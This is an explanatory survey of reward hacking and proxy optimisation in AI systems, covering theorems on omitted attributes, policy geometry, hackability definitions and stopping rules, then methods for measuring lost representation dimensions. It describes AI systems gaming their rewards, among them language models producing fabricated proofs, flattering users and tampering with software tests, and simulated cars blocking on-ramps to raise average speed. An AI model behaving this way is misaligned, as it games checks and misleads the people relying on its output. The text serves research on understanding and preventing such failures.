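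For example, suppose two dimensions are equally important but the evaluation covers only one, and the quality of each is the square root of the budget spent on it. Ideally, each would get half the budget. If the reward and the absorbed goal have equal influence, the covered dimension gets 80% and the other gets 20%. If the reward has nine tenths of the influence, the covered dimension gets about 99%. Unlike the contractor's care, the uncovered dimension shrinks but does not disappear, because the first small amount spent on it improves its quality so much.

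Wang and Huang conclude that *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits gaps in its evaluation to score well without doing what its designers want, is a structural result of optimisation and not a correctable bug. However, they compare the trained system with an ideal one. Their paper, like Minimal Balance, does not show whether the trained system is better or worse than the one the designers started with.

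They also argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, and each tool and each pair adds one dimension of quality, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows about as fast as the number of pairs, the evaluation will cover a shrinking share of the dimensions. Whether the harm grows at the same rate depends on which dimensions the evaluation leaves out, since a small share of the dimensions could include most of what people care about.

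### Harm with nothing left out

A proxy can fail even if it includes every attribute of the goal. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study *tradeoff proxies*, which rise with every attribute in the goal but may weigh them differently. They imagine an AI system that runs a restaurant, whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and which has accurate data on both. Depending on how it weighs them, the system may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

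Their theorem concerns the *efficient* states, in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the feasible states lie within a bounded range, no tradeoff proxy leads to a state worse than the efficient state with the lowest goal value, and some tradeoff proxy leads to that state. In Neth's example, the efficient states form a curve between (0, 4.25) and (4.25, 0), and the goal value is lowest at its ends. The table shows where several proxies lead.

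| Proxy | Final state | Goal (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 2*x* + *y* | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 20*x* + *y* | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| *x* | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Giving happiness twice its proper weight does little harm, but giving it twenty times its proper weight is as bad as leaving beauty out. Including every attribute at least keeps the outcome efficient, so a tradeoff proxy could never lead to (0, 0), the worst state of all. A tradeoff proxy can reach the worst feasible state only if the feasible region has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

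They also ask whether checking the proxy against the goal in many states would protect designers. In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches, which gives four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. A proxy that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 is right for three of the four settings, yet maximising it causes the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and one wrong value can still be enough to cause a crash.

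Cross and colleagues prove that, for worlds that vary continuously, no test of this kind can exclude every catastrophic proxy, however strict it is. They construct a proxy by adding a narrow spike to the goal at its worst state, so that this state scores highest on the proxy. If the spike is narrow enough, random sampling will almost never land on it, but a powerful enough optimiser will find it.

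They claim only that such proxies exist. The spike is an artificial construction, and they expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would serve people well. Their results show that passing such a test cannot guarantee safety, but estimating the probability of disaster would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce, and their model does not include that.

### Compressing the goal into a score

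*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general explanation of reward hacking, the *proxy compression hypothesis*. People care about many features of a language model's output, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but an evaluator has to compress them into a score, so different behaviours can receive the same score. For instance, a flawed evaluator might give full marks to both a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated one.

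Under the hypothesis, two other forces turn this loss of information into reward hacking. Training strongly pushes the model towards behaviour that gets a high score with little effort. The model and its evaluator also adapt to each other during training, often in ways that preserve the evaluator's blind spots.

When a fabricated proof and a valid one score equally, training favours the fabricated one only if it is easier to produce. This difference in effort plays the same role as the shared resource in the theorem about omitted attributes. Reducing many features to one number can be harmless, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's goal is also a single number that depends on *L* attributes. It causes harm when the score ranks two behaviours as equal, or in the wrong order, and people care about the difference.

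The hypothesis is useful for organising known cases, and Wang and colleagues use it to connect padded answers, flattery of users, fabricated reasoning and tampering with software tests. But almost every case of reward hacking will fit it, because any practical reward is simpler than the goal behind it. To predict a particular failure, a developer would also have to know which behaviours the evaluator fails to distinguish and which of them are easiest for the model to learn.

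Wang and colleagues classify fabricated reasoning as "representation-level exploitation". The term can mislead, because the compression in their hypothesis happens between the goal and the score, not in the model's activations.

### From attributes to activations

These results all concern attributes of the world, such as the diversity of recommended content, or of a system's output, such as its accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem holds regardless of how the machine works internally. A recommendation system that minimises diversity might even need to track it precisely, to calculate how much more could be exchanged for revenue.

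The theorem might be applied to the network itself by treating directions in the representation as attributes. It would then imply that training shrinks every direction the proxy does not need, provided that shrinking a direction frees something that can raise the proxy. Shrinking an unmeasured direction helps only if keeping it has a disadvantage, such as incurring a penalty on large weights or using limited network capacity. An argument for dimension loss has to identify this disadvantage and show that training goes far enough to gain the benefit of removing it, because the theorem assumes an optimiser that reaches the highest possible proxy value, and developers usually stop training a network well before that.

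## Proxy rewards in reinforcement learning

The theorem about omitted attributes describes the end point of optimisation, but developers who stop earlier need to know what happens before then. A geometric account describes this for reinforcement learning, in which an *agent* repeatedly observes its state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, in which later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones.

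### Policies as points

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. With two states and two actions, the list has four entries, so each policy is a point in four-dimensional space. A reward function is a list of the same length, and a policy's total reward is the dot product of the two lists. The reward function therefore gives a direction in this space, and a policy's total reward is higher the further its point lies in that direction.

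An agent cannot achieve every combination of frequencies, because it reaches a state only as often as its earlier actions lead there. The achievable combinations form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape that generalises the polygon to any number of dimensions. Its corners correspond to policies without randomness. With *S* states and *A* actions, the polytope has *S*(*A* − 1) dimensions, so two states and two actions give a polygon.

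Suppose a news app shows a reader one story at a time, choosing between an investigation, a piece of gossip and a week-old story. With one state and three actions, the app's possible policies form a triangle. The true reward is the reader's satisfaction, which is 1 for an investigation, 0.8 for gossip and 0 for an old story. The proxy reward is clicks, with values of 0.8, 1 and 0 respectively. The app starts in the middle of the triangle, showing each kind of story a third of the time.

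The fastest way to gain clicks is to replace the old stories with more investigations and more gossip, which also raises satisfaction. Once the old stories are gone, the policy has reached an edge of the triangle. The app can then gain clicks only by replacing investigations with gossip, so the path turns along the edge and satisfaction falls.

| Position | Investigations | Gossip | Old stories | Clicks (proxy) | Satisfaction (true reward) |
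|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Edge | 44% | 56% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Corner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Inside the polytope, the steepest path follows the direction of the proxy, so the true reward rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. The true reward can start to fall only when the path meets a face and turns, and only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. In the app, these angles are about 22° and 11°. If the rewards had been less than 11° apart, satisfaction would have kept rising along the edge.

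In a larger environment, the path meets one face after another, and at each one it may turn in a direction that lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path. The path therefore points further and further away from the proxy's direction, which is how they explain why more optimisation pressure makes a decline in the true reward more likely. They expect most training methods to follow roughly this path because it resembles gradient-based optimisation, but they do not prove this.

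### How often the true reward fell

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such declines in small artificial environments, including grids up to 14 squares wide, grids with a cliff along one side, branching trees, and environments with up to 512 states and random transitions. In each one, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They varied the optimisation pressure by changing how random the policy was.

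They scaled each reward so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. They measured a drop as the highest true reward at any level of pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. By this measure, the news app has a drop of 0.09. A drop occurred in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases.

That figure counts every drop, however slight, and small drops were much more common than large ones. It also comes from random rewards, whereas designers choose a proxy because it seems related to their goal, so the rate in real projects could be quite different. In another set of random environments, drops tended to be larger when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was wider, as expected from the geometry, but the angle accounted for only about 8% of the variation in their size. The number of states made no clear difference.

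### Stopping before the turn

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. If the designer knows that the true reward lies within some angle *θ* of the proxy, training should stop as soon as *θ* plus the angle between the path and the proxy exceeds 90°, because continuing would lower at least one reward that could be the true one. Equivalently, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin *θ* times what it would be if the path ran straight along the proxy.

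The edge of the app's triangle is at 79° to the proxy. Adding a bound of 22° gives 101°, which is more than 90°, so the app stops at the edge, where satisfaction is highest. If the designer wrongly set the bound at 5°, the sum would be only 84°, and the app would go on to show nothing but gossip.

The stopping rule prevented every drop in the true reward in experiments by Karwowski and colleagues. But it is pessimistic, since it stops optimisation when any candidate for the true reward would fall, even if most would still rise. The rule led to an average loss of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The median loss was close to zero in the random environments and over 40% in the cliff grids.

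The rule requires the designer to know the angle, which is difficult because the angle depends on the rewards for all states and actions. A proxy may be accurate for everything an agent has done so far but wrong about a strategy nobody has tried. The bounty for cobras, for example, was a sensible measure until people began to breed cobras. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but those judgements would have to cover unfamiliar behaviour too.

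### Proxies that are safe at any pressure

Designers would not need a stopping rule if they could find a proxy that was safe to maximise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and *unhackable* if no switch can do this.

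In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, because any plan the proxy ranks above another cleans at least as many rooms.

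If the robot may act at random, this second proxy is hackable too. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else, so its average proxy reward and average true reward are both 0.6. Another policy cleans the attic on half of all days and the kitchen every day, for an average proxy reward of 0.5 and an average true reward of 1.5. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, although its true reward is much lower.

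Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if both rewards rank the policies identically or one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. This is because, if the two rewards point even one degree apart, some direction in the polytope raises one slightly and lowers the other, and any policy in the interior can be changed a little in that direction. Excluding policies with low proxy scores, or very random ones, does not help, because the remaining set still has an interior. If designers allow only a finite list of policies, such as those without randomness, there are always unhackable pairs that avoid both exceptions.

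The theorem needs no assumption about scarce resources or diminishing returns, but its conclusion is weaker than that of the theorem about omitted attributes. It proves that a harmful move exists, but not that training would ever make it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts cases where excellent behaviour scores badly on the proxy. For example, a proxy for washing dishes might give a robot no reward for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. The definition also cannot help a designer choose between proxies, because almost all of them fail to meet it.

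### Comparing with a base policy

According to *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a designer chooses a proxy by imagining some ordinary range of behaviour and picking a measure that tracks the goal within it. The paper calls this behaviour the *base policy* and requires the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated over the states and actions it produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

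Whether the proxy is hackable depends on the base policy. If the news app's base policy shows all three kinds of story equally often, the correlation between clicks and satisfaction is 0.93, and maximising clicks raises satisfaction from 0.6 to 0.8. The proxy is not hackable in this case, even though satisfaction peaks and falls along the way. If the base policy instead shows 85% investigations, 5% gossip and 10% old stories, the correlation is slightly higher, at 0.95. But satisfaction starts at 0.89, so maximising clicks lowers it to 0.8, and the proxy is hackable.

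Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated tasks. In one, a few self-driving cars influence highway traffic. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the cars drive as people do. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. It also fell below the base policy's level in the other four tasks. One of these was training a language model, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

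They also derive a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)).

Here *χ*² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the old policy's. It equals the ratio of new frequency to old, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. For the app that starts with 85% investigations, switching entirely to gossip gives a *χ*² of 19, and the formula does not guarantee any improvement. A small shift to 90% investigations, 6% gossip and 4% old stories gives a *χ*² of 0.04, and the formula guarantees that satisfaction rises by at least 0.04, compared with an actual rise of 0.06.

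The designer still needs to know *r*, but can estimate it from ordinary behaviour instead of from every strategy an agent might discover. The formula suggests subtracting a penalty based on *χ*² during training. This brought the true reward in the traffic task to −1,150, which is better than the base policy's and not far from the −930 that Laidlaw and colleagues reached by training on the true reward.

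Penalising changes in a policy's occupancy, meaning how often it reaches each state, can work where penalising changes in its individual actions does not. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly lower insulin doses at each step added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in occupancy improved on the base policy, but penalising changes in the choice of dose did not.

### How much a proxy must specify

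*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a formula for the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. For proxies that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them, this minimum is *D*/*p*, an astronomical number.

The quantity *p* concerns how reliably an agent can bring about a particular outcome. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent could achieve it, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Then *p* is the highest of these averages. The quantity *D* is related to the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. If *V* is the lowest acceptable average reward, and *b* is roughly what an agent would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to the true one, then

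*D* = *V* log₂(*V*/*b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *b*)).

With *V* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. But if no specific outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. The designer has to specify the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy must in effect contain a long list of safe alternatives.

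The large number of bits depends on the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. Learning that one outcome is terrible then gives no information about a nearly identical one. The paper relaxes this by letting known groups of outcomes share a reward, but the groups remain independent of each other. Human preferences probably have more structure. A rule such as "keep people alive" covers a vast number of outcomes, and if a few such rules captured most of what matters, far fewer bits might be enough.

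The paper also shows that a poor proxy can still help a limited agent. The baseline is the best policy for an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the true reward. If several policies tie for best given this ignorance but actually differ in quality, then for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget improves on the baseline at some level of optimisation pressure. The proof uses a KL penalty to keep the agent close to the tied policies, so that a slight preference for the better ones can help before the agent is able to seek out extreme outcomes where the proxy is wrong. The theorem does not establish that every poor proxy will help or that the improvement will be large.

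### Two meanings of direction

A direction in the polytope is a change in how often an agent takes each action in each state, whereas directions in a representation concern a network's activations. Training moves a policy towards a face or corner of the polytope, but the polytope keeps all its dimensions because the environment determines its shape.

The app's narrow behaviour, like the essay-writing model's, does not show whether its network's activations still separate investigations from old stories. Karwowski and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates a value for each state directly, instead of neural networks. The true reward therefore dropped in their experiments without any learned representation that could lose dimensions.

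The two kinds of direction could be linked, but none of these papers establishes that they are. An agent that stops visiting certain states also stops receiving training examples from them. The activations that distinguish those states might then shrink, if training discourages keeping them. Experiments on game-playing agents have found that representations can lose rank during training, but this finding alone does not connect the loss to a turn along a face of the polytope.

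Researchers could test for a connection between dimension loss and the decline in true reward by saving copies of an agent before, at and after the peak of its true reward, then running each copy on the same fixed set of states, including states the agent no longer visits. If dimension loss causes the decline, the relevant directions should shrink before or as the true reward falls, and restoring them should recover at least some of the lost reward.

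## What it means for a representation to lose a dimension

Researchers can compare saved copies of a network to test whether losing a dimension caused a decline, but only if they know what counts as losing one. Several different conditions can look like such a loss from outside the network.

### Five conditions that look alike

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a reward that ignores the user's age. Afterwards, parents complain that the chatbot does not simplify its answers for children. The developer suspects that the chatbot's activations no longer distinguish children from adults. The table lists five possible explanations, with a test for each.

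| State of the child–adult distinction | Test |
|---|---|
| The model never learned it | Training history: look for it in copies saved earlier |
| Its variance has shrunk | Spectrum: compare the variance along its direction before and after |
| The activations no longer reveal it | Probe: train a classifier to recover it from them |
| A probe can recover it, but it does not affect the answers | Intervention: change the value along its direction and see whether the answers change |
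| It affects the answers only on inputs that have become rare | Sampling: collect such inputs on purpose and repeat the intervention on them |

A model can lose a dimension only if it once had it, so the first thing to check is the model's training history. Comparing two copies saved during training may not be enough, since the number of dimensions in use can rise and fall. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed several models as they learned to predict text. The effective rank fell at first, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. A developer who compared two copies could therefore find a loss or a gain, depending on when the copies were saved.

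To train the probe, the developer needs conversations in which the user's age is known. If half the users are children, a probe that is right 50% of the time is no better than guessing. The developer should train a new probe for each copy of the model, because the distinction may have moved to a different direction. A linear probe's failure is only weak evidence that the distinction has been erased, since a nonlinear probe might still detect it, and the model's later layers, which are also nonlinear, might still use it. But a powerful probe trained on many examples may predict the user's age from details such as spelling, even if the model never does.

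An intervention tests whether the model uses the distinction between children and adults. The developer takes a conversation with a child, moves the activations along the corresponding direction to a value typical of adults, and compares the model's answers with and without the change. If the answers are the same, the model may not be using the distinction, or it may have a second copy of it elsewhere.

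The chatbot may still simplify its answers for users who state their age, but hardly any users do, so a sample of users could miss this. Training itself can make inputs rare, for example when an agent stops visiting certain states.

A representation loses a dimension only when that dimension shrinks or is erased. If a probe can still recover the distinction as well as before and the variance along that dimension has not fallen, the model has changed how it uses its representation, and dimension loss does not explain the parents' complaints.

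### Counting the dimensions in use

To measure shrinkage, researchers run the network on a set of inputs, subtract the average activation vector, and compute the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of activations varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue *λ*ᵢ is the variance of the activations along one of them. The list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, is the *covariance spectrum*. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the variance shares *p*ᵢ, which add up to 1.

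Two common measures turn the shares into a count of dimensions:

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

participation ratio = (Σ *λ*ᵢ)² / Σ *λ*ᵢ² = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ²

The exponent in the first formula is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when all the shares are equal. If *k* directions have equal variance and the rest have none, both measures equal *k*. In general, a measure of effective dimensionality gives the number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual spread (Del Giudice, 2020).

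With shares of 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is ln 2, so the effective rank is 2, and the participation ratio is 1/(0.25 + 0.25), which is also 2. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.325, so the effective rank is about 1.38, while the participation ratio is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), which is about 1.22.

| Variance shares | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
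| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 0.9, and 0.001 in each of 100 other directions | 2.19 | 1.23 |

*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting both the effective rank and the participation ratio, and the last row shows why. Spreading the remaining tenth of the variance over 100 directions raises the effective rank considerably but hardly changes the participation ratio, which depends mostly on the directions with the most variance.

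In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli introduced the first measure for signal processing. They wanted a count that could vary smoothly, because the ordinary rank of a matrix is a whole number and counts every direction with any variance at all. For example, two strongly correlated quantities have a covariance matrix of rank 2 but an effective rank only slightly above 1.

Researchers apply the formula to different quantities. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) uses the singular values of the activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances if the activations average zero. Variance shares of 0.9 and 0.1 then become 0.75 and 0.25, and the result is 1.75 instead of 1.38. Li and colleagues also call their measure RankMe but compute it from variance shares, so values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

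### Complete and dimensional collapse

Representations can lose dimensions in *contrastive learning*, a way of training image networks without labels. The training procedure makes two distorted versions of each image. The loss is low when the network gives similar vectors to versions of the same image and different vectors to different images. Without the second requirement, the network could minimise the loss by giving every image the same vector. The vectors would then have zero variance in every direction, which is called *complete collapse*.

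In *dimensional collapse*, the vectors still differ but span fewer dimensions than are available. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes it as redundancy between the dimensions. For example, if three activations are always equal, together they contribute only one dimension.

Contrastive learning pushes the representations of different images apart, but they can still lose dimensions. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) used SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, to train a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then computed the covariance spectrum of the network's 128-number output vectors on images held back from training. The vectors barely varied along a number of directions, although they had not collapsed to a point.

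The claim about collapse concerns dimensional collapse, which can occur even when a network scores well on its proxy. Developers would notice complete collapse at once, because the network would respond identically to every input and score badly on almost any proxy.

Effective rank and participation ratio depend only on each direction's share of the total variance. If every variance shrinks by the same factor, these shares stay the same, so neither measure changes until the total reaches zero and the shares become undefined. Researchers therefore need to record the total variance as well to detect a collapse that is even in all directions.

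### When the count misleads

Suppose a layer of the chatbot encodes whether the user is a child and whether the question is about mathematics. The two properties are independent, and each is encoded as +1 or −1 with equal frequency. Each has a variance of 1, so each has a 0.5 share of the total variance. If training multiplies the child–adult value by one third, its variance falls to one ninth, the shares become 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank drops from 2 to 1.38. Yet the layer has lost no information, because the next layer can recover the original value by multiplying by three.

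This changes if random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 enters after the shrinking. With values of ±1/3, a later layer that checks only the sign would misclassify a child as an adult in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. If the values had shrunk to ±0.01, it would be wrong 46% of the time, almost as often as guessing would be. How much the shrinkage matters therefore depends on the noise, which in a real network could include rounding error and interference from other features in the same direction.

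A network can also lose a dimension without a change in its effective rank. If training erased the child–adult distinction and created an equally strong one between long and short questions, the effective rank would stay at 2. Effective rank does not identify which directions the network has kept, so a developer concerned about one property has to measure the variance along that property's direction.

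The relation between rank and performance is also inconsistent. Garrido and colleagues examined 110 image networks trained by five self-supervised methods. Within each method, networks with a higher effective rank generally performed better when a simple classifier used their representations for other tasks. But a high rank was necessary for good performance, not sufficient. On one set of car photographs, the best network from one method did not have the highest rank. They advise against using rank to compare networks trained by different methods.

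Li and colleagues found the opposite relation in language models during training on text. They tested six models on SciQ, a set of science questions with four possible answers each. Accuracy tended to be higher at stages of training when the effective rank was lower, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. A model's rank can therefore fall while an ability improves, but the correlation does not show that losing rank improved the answers, because both quantities change as training proceeds.

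### Directions with little variance

If a network kept everything important in the directions where its representations have the most variance, researchers could ignore the rest. Li and colleagues tested this on SciQ by removing the top 10 of these directions from the models' representations in one condition and keeping only those 10 in another. They repeated both tests with the top 50.

| Directions available to OLMo-2-7B | Accuracy on SciQ |
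|---|---|
| All | 0.970 |
| All except the top 10 | 0.966 |
| All except the top 50 | 0.970 |
| Only the top 50 | 0.308 |
| Only the top 10 | 0.155 |

The results for the other five models were similar. Removing the top 10 directions never changed accuracy by more than about 0.01, while keeping only those 10 left accuracy between 0.199 and 0.232. A direction's variance is therefore a poor measure of its importance. A training method that erased many small directions could badly damage an ability while hardly changing the largest ones, and hence the participation ratio.

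The experiment removed all the small directions together, so it does not show which of them matter. A model that had only lost its knowledge of science should score about 0.25, the accuracy expected from guessing. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.155, which suggests that such a drastic cut also disrupted the model in other ways. Removing the top 10 directions did no harm, but they may still have contained useful information that the remaining directions also held.

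### Layers, inputs and averages

Whether researchers find a collapse also depends on which layer they measure. SimCLR places a small network, called a *projector*, between the representation and the loss, and developers discard it after training. The 128-number vectors that lost dimensions were the projector's output. The 2,048-number representation that feeds into the projector, which developers keep, did not collapse in the same way. When Jing and colleagues trained a network without a projector, the representation itself lost dimensions, and a linear probe identified the objects in 51.5% of the images, compared with 66.5% with the projector.

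Jing and colleagues also applied the loss directly to a fixed part of the 2,048-number representation, without a projector, and accuracy was 62.7%. The coordinates outside that part still contained useful information because a shortcut connection carried it forward from an earlier layer that training did adjust. Coordinates that a loss never uses directly may therefore remain informative.

Dimensionality varies across layers in language models too. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participation ratio in a Llama 3 model rose towards the middle layers and then fell. A low value in the last layer may reflect how the network is organised. To attribute it to later training, researchers have to compare the same layer before and after that training.

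The inputs must also be the same. If every test conversation involves an adult, the child–adult direction will have little or no variance, however well the model can recognise children. Liu and colleagues therefore propose running every copy of a model on one fixed set of texts covering several subjects. Otherwise, a change in the texts could be mistaken for a change in the model.

Even with suitable texts, using too few of them makes the participation ratio too low. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the size of this error. For a network in which researchers can record every activation, it reduces to

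1/estimate ≈ 1/number of inputs + 1/true value.

If the true value is 100, a sample of 100 inputs gives an estimate of about 50, and 10,000 inputs give about 99. A small sample can also hide much of a real loss. If training reduced the true value from 400 to 100, the estimate from 100 inputs would fall only from 80 to 50. Chun and colleagues provide a corrected estimator that varies much less with sample size.

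Noise usually raises the estimated number of dimensions, because it adds some variance in every direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for representations of individual tokens, which researchers estimate by averaging over the contexts where each token appears. The noise comes from variation between contexts, which differed by a factor of 700 among the training runs compared, so the raw values could have ranked the models wrongly. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and measures only the variation that the halves share.

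The participation ratio also depends on whether the average activation is subtracted first, which is called *centring*. Suppose training adds the same constant, 5, to every input's value along a third direction of the chatbot's representation, while the two properties keep their variance of 1. The inputs are as easy to tell apart as before, and the centred participation ratio is still 2. Without centring, the constant counts as 25 units of variation, and the ratio falls to 1.16. Liu and colleagues recommend computing the similarity between activation vectors both with and without centring, to distinguish a shift like this from a real narrowing.

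### Evidence that would establish a loss

For the chatbot, the developer would start with a copy saved before the reward training. A probe should be able to identify children from that copy's activations, and moving the activations along the child–adult direction should change how simple the answers are. Both results together would show that the model had learned the distinction and used it.

The later copy should then have less variance along that direction, relative to the noise, than the earlier copy does on the same conversations and at the same layer. Newly trained linear and nonlinear probes should do clearly worse at that layer and at later ones. The conversations would have to include many with children, even if children rarely use the chatbot. A fall in effective rank would be consistent with this loss, but the developer wouldn't need one to establish the loss.

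To test whether the loss caused the complaints, the developer could erase the direction in the earlier copy and see if its answers to children become as unsuitable as the later copy's. If the loss caused them, restoring the distinction in the later copy should make its answers to children simpler again.

Part of the collapse claim is that the proxy caused the loss. Testing this requires training a second chatbot from the same starting copy, for equally long, with a reward that depends on how well the answer suits the user's age. If that chatbot also lost the direction, something other than leaving age out of the reward would have to explain the loss.

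## How training on one objective can shrink unmeasured directions

Training a second chatbot on a reward that depends on age could show that leaving age out of the first reward caused the loss, but not how. The proxy alone would leave an unmeasured direction unchanged, so something else must shrink it. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms.

### A worked example

A hypothetical network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. A matrix *W* turns the inputs into a representation with two activations, *h* = *Wx*. The first and second columns of *W* are the directions that encode *x*₁ and *x*₂, respectively. They start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each activation initially encodes one input. The network's prediction is the first activation, and the proxy rewards only how closely this matches *x*₁, so the second direction is unmeasured.

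The training loss is

½ × (average squared error) + (*λ*/2) × ‖*W*‖²,

where ‖*W*‖² is the sum of the squares of the four weights. The second term is *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights, and *λ* sets its strength.

In an idealised form of training called gradient flow, each weight changes continuously, at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. Let *w* be the weight that carries *x*₂ to the second activation. Changing *w* does not affect the prediction, so the squared error contributes nothing to the slope, while the penalty contributes *λw*. Hence d*w*/d*t* = −*λw*, and because *w* starts at 1,

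*w* = *e*^(−*λt*).

The table shows the result for *λ* = 0.01. The last column assumes that noise with a variance of 0.01 enters when a later layer or a probe reads the representation.

| Time *t* | Variance along the *x*₂ direction | Participation ratio | Share of *x*₂'s variance that a linear probe can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.135 | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
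| 400 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The weight that carries *x*₁ settles at about 0.99, so the prediction stays almost perfect and the change is not visible in the proxy. At *t* = 200, the participation ratio has nearly reached its minimum of 1, although a probe could still recover about two thirds of *x*₂. A developer who looked only at the ratio would conclude too early that the information was gone.

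If *λ* is zero, *w* stays at 1 however long training lasts. The metric's indifference to *x*₂ does not erase it.

*Interference* can also shrink the representation of *x*₂, even without weight decay. Although *x*₂ is irrelevant to the target, encoding it in a direction that the prediction uses makes the prediction worse. Suppose there is no weight decay and the *x*₂ column starts at (0.6, 0.8). Its first entry adds unwanted variation to the prediction, so reducing the squared error shrinks that entry as *e*^(−*t*), a hundred times faster than weight decay did in the table. The second entry stays at 0.8, so the variance due to *x*₂ falls from 1 to 0.64. If the representation had only one activation, *x*₂ would disappear from it.

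### Weight decay and low rank

Developers usually train networks by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) or a variant, updating the weights after each small batch of examples. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) explain in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* why weight decay leads to low-rank weight matrices under SGD. Each step multiplies the existing matrix by 1 − 2*μλ*, where *μ* is the learning rate and *λ* is the strength of weight decay, and adds an update computed from the current batch. In an ordinary fully connected layer, each example's update has rank at most one, so a batch of *B* examples adds at most *B* to the rank.

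After *n* steps, the matrix is the sum of *n* recent updates, with a combined rank of at most *nB*, and a remnant of the old matrix that shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Late in training, the matrix is therefore within a relative error *ε* of some matrix whose rank is at most about

*B* ln(2/*ε*) / (2*μλ*).

Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lower this limit. Without weight decay there is no limit, because the old matrix never shrinks.

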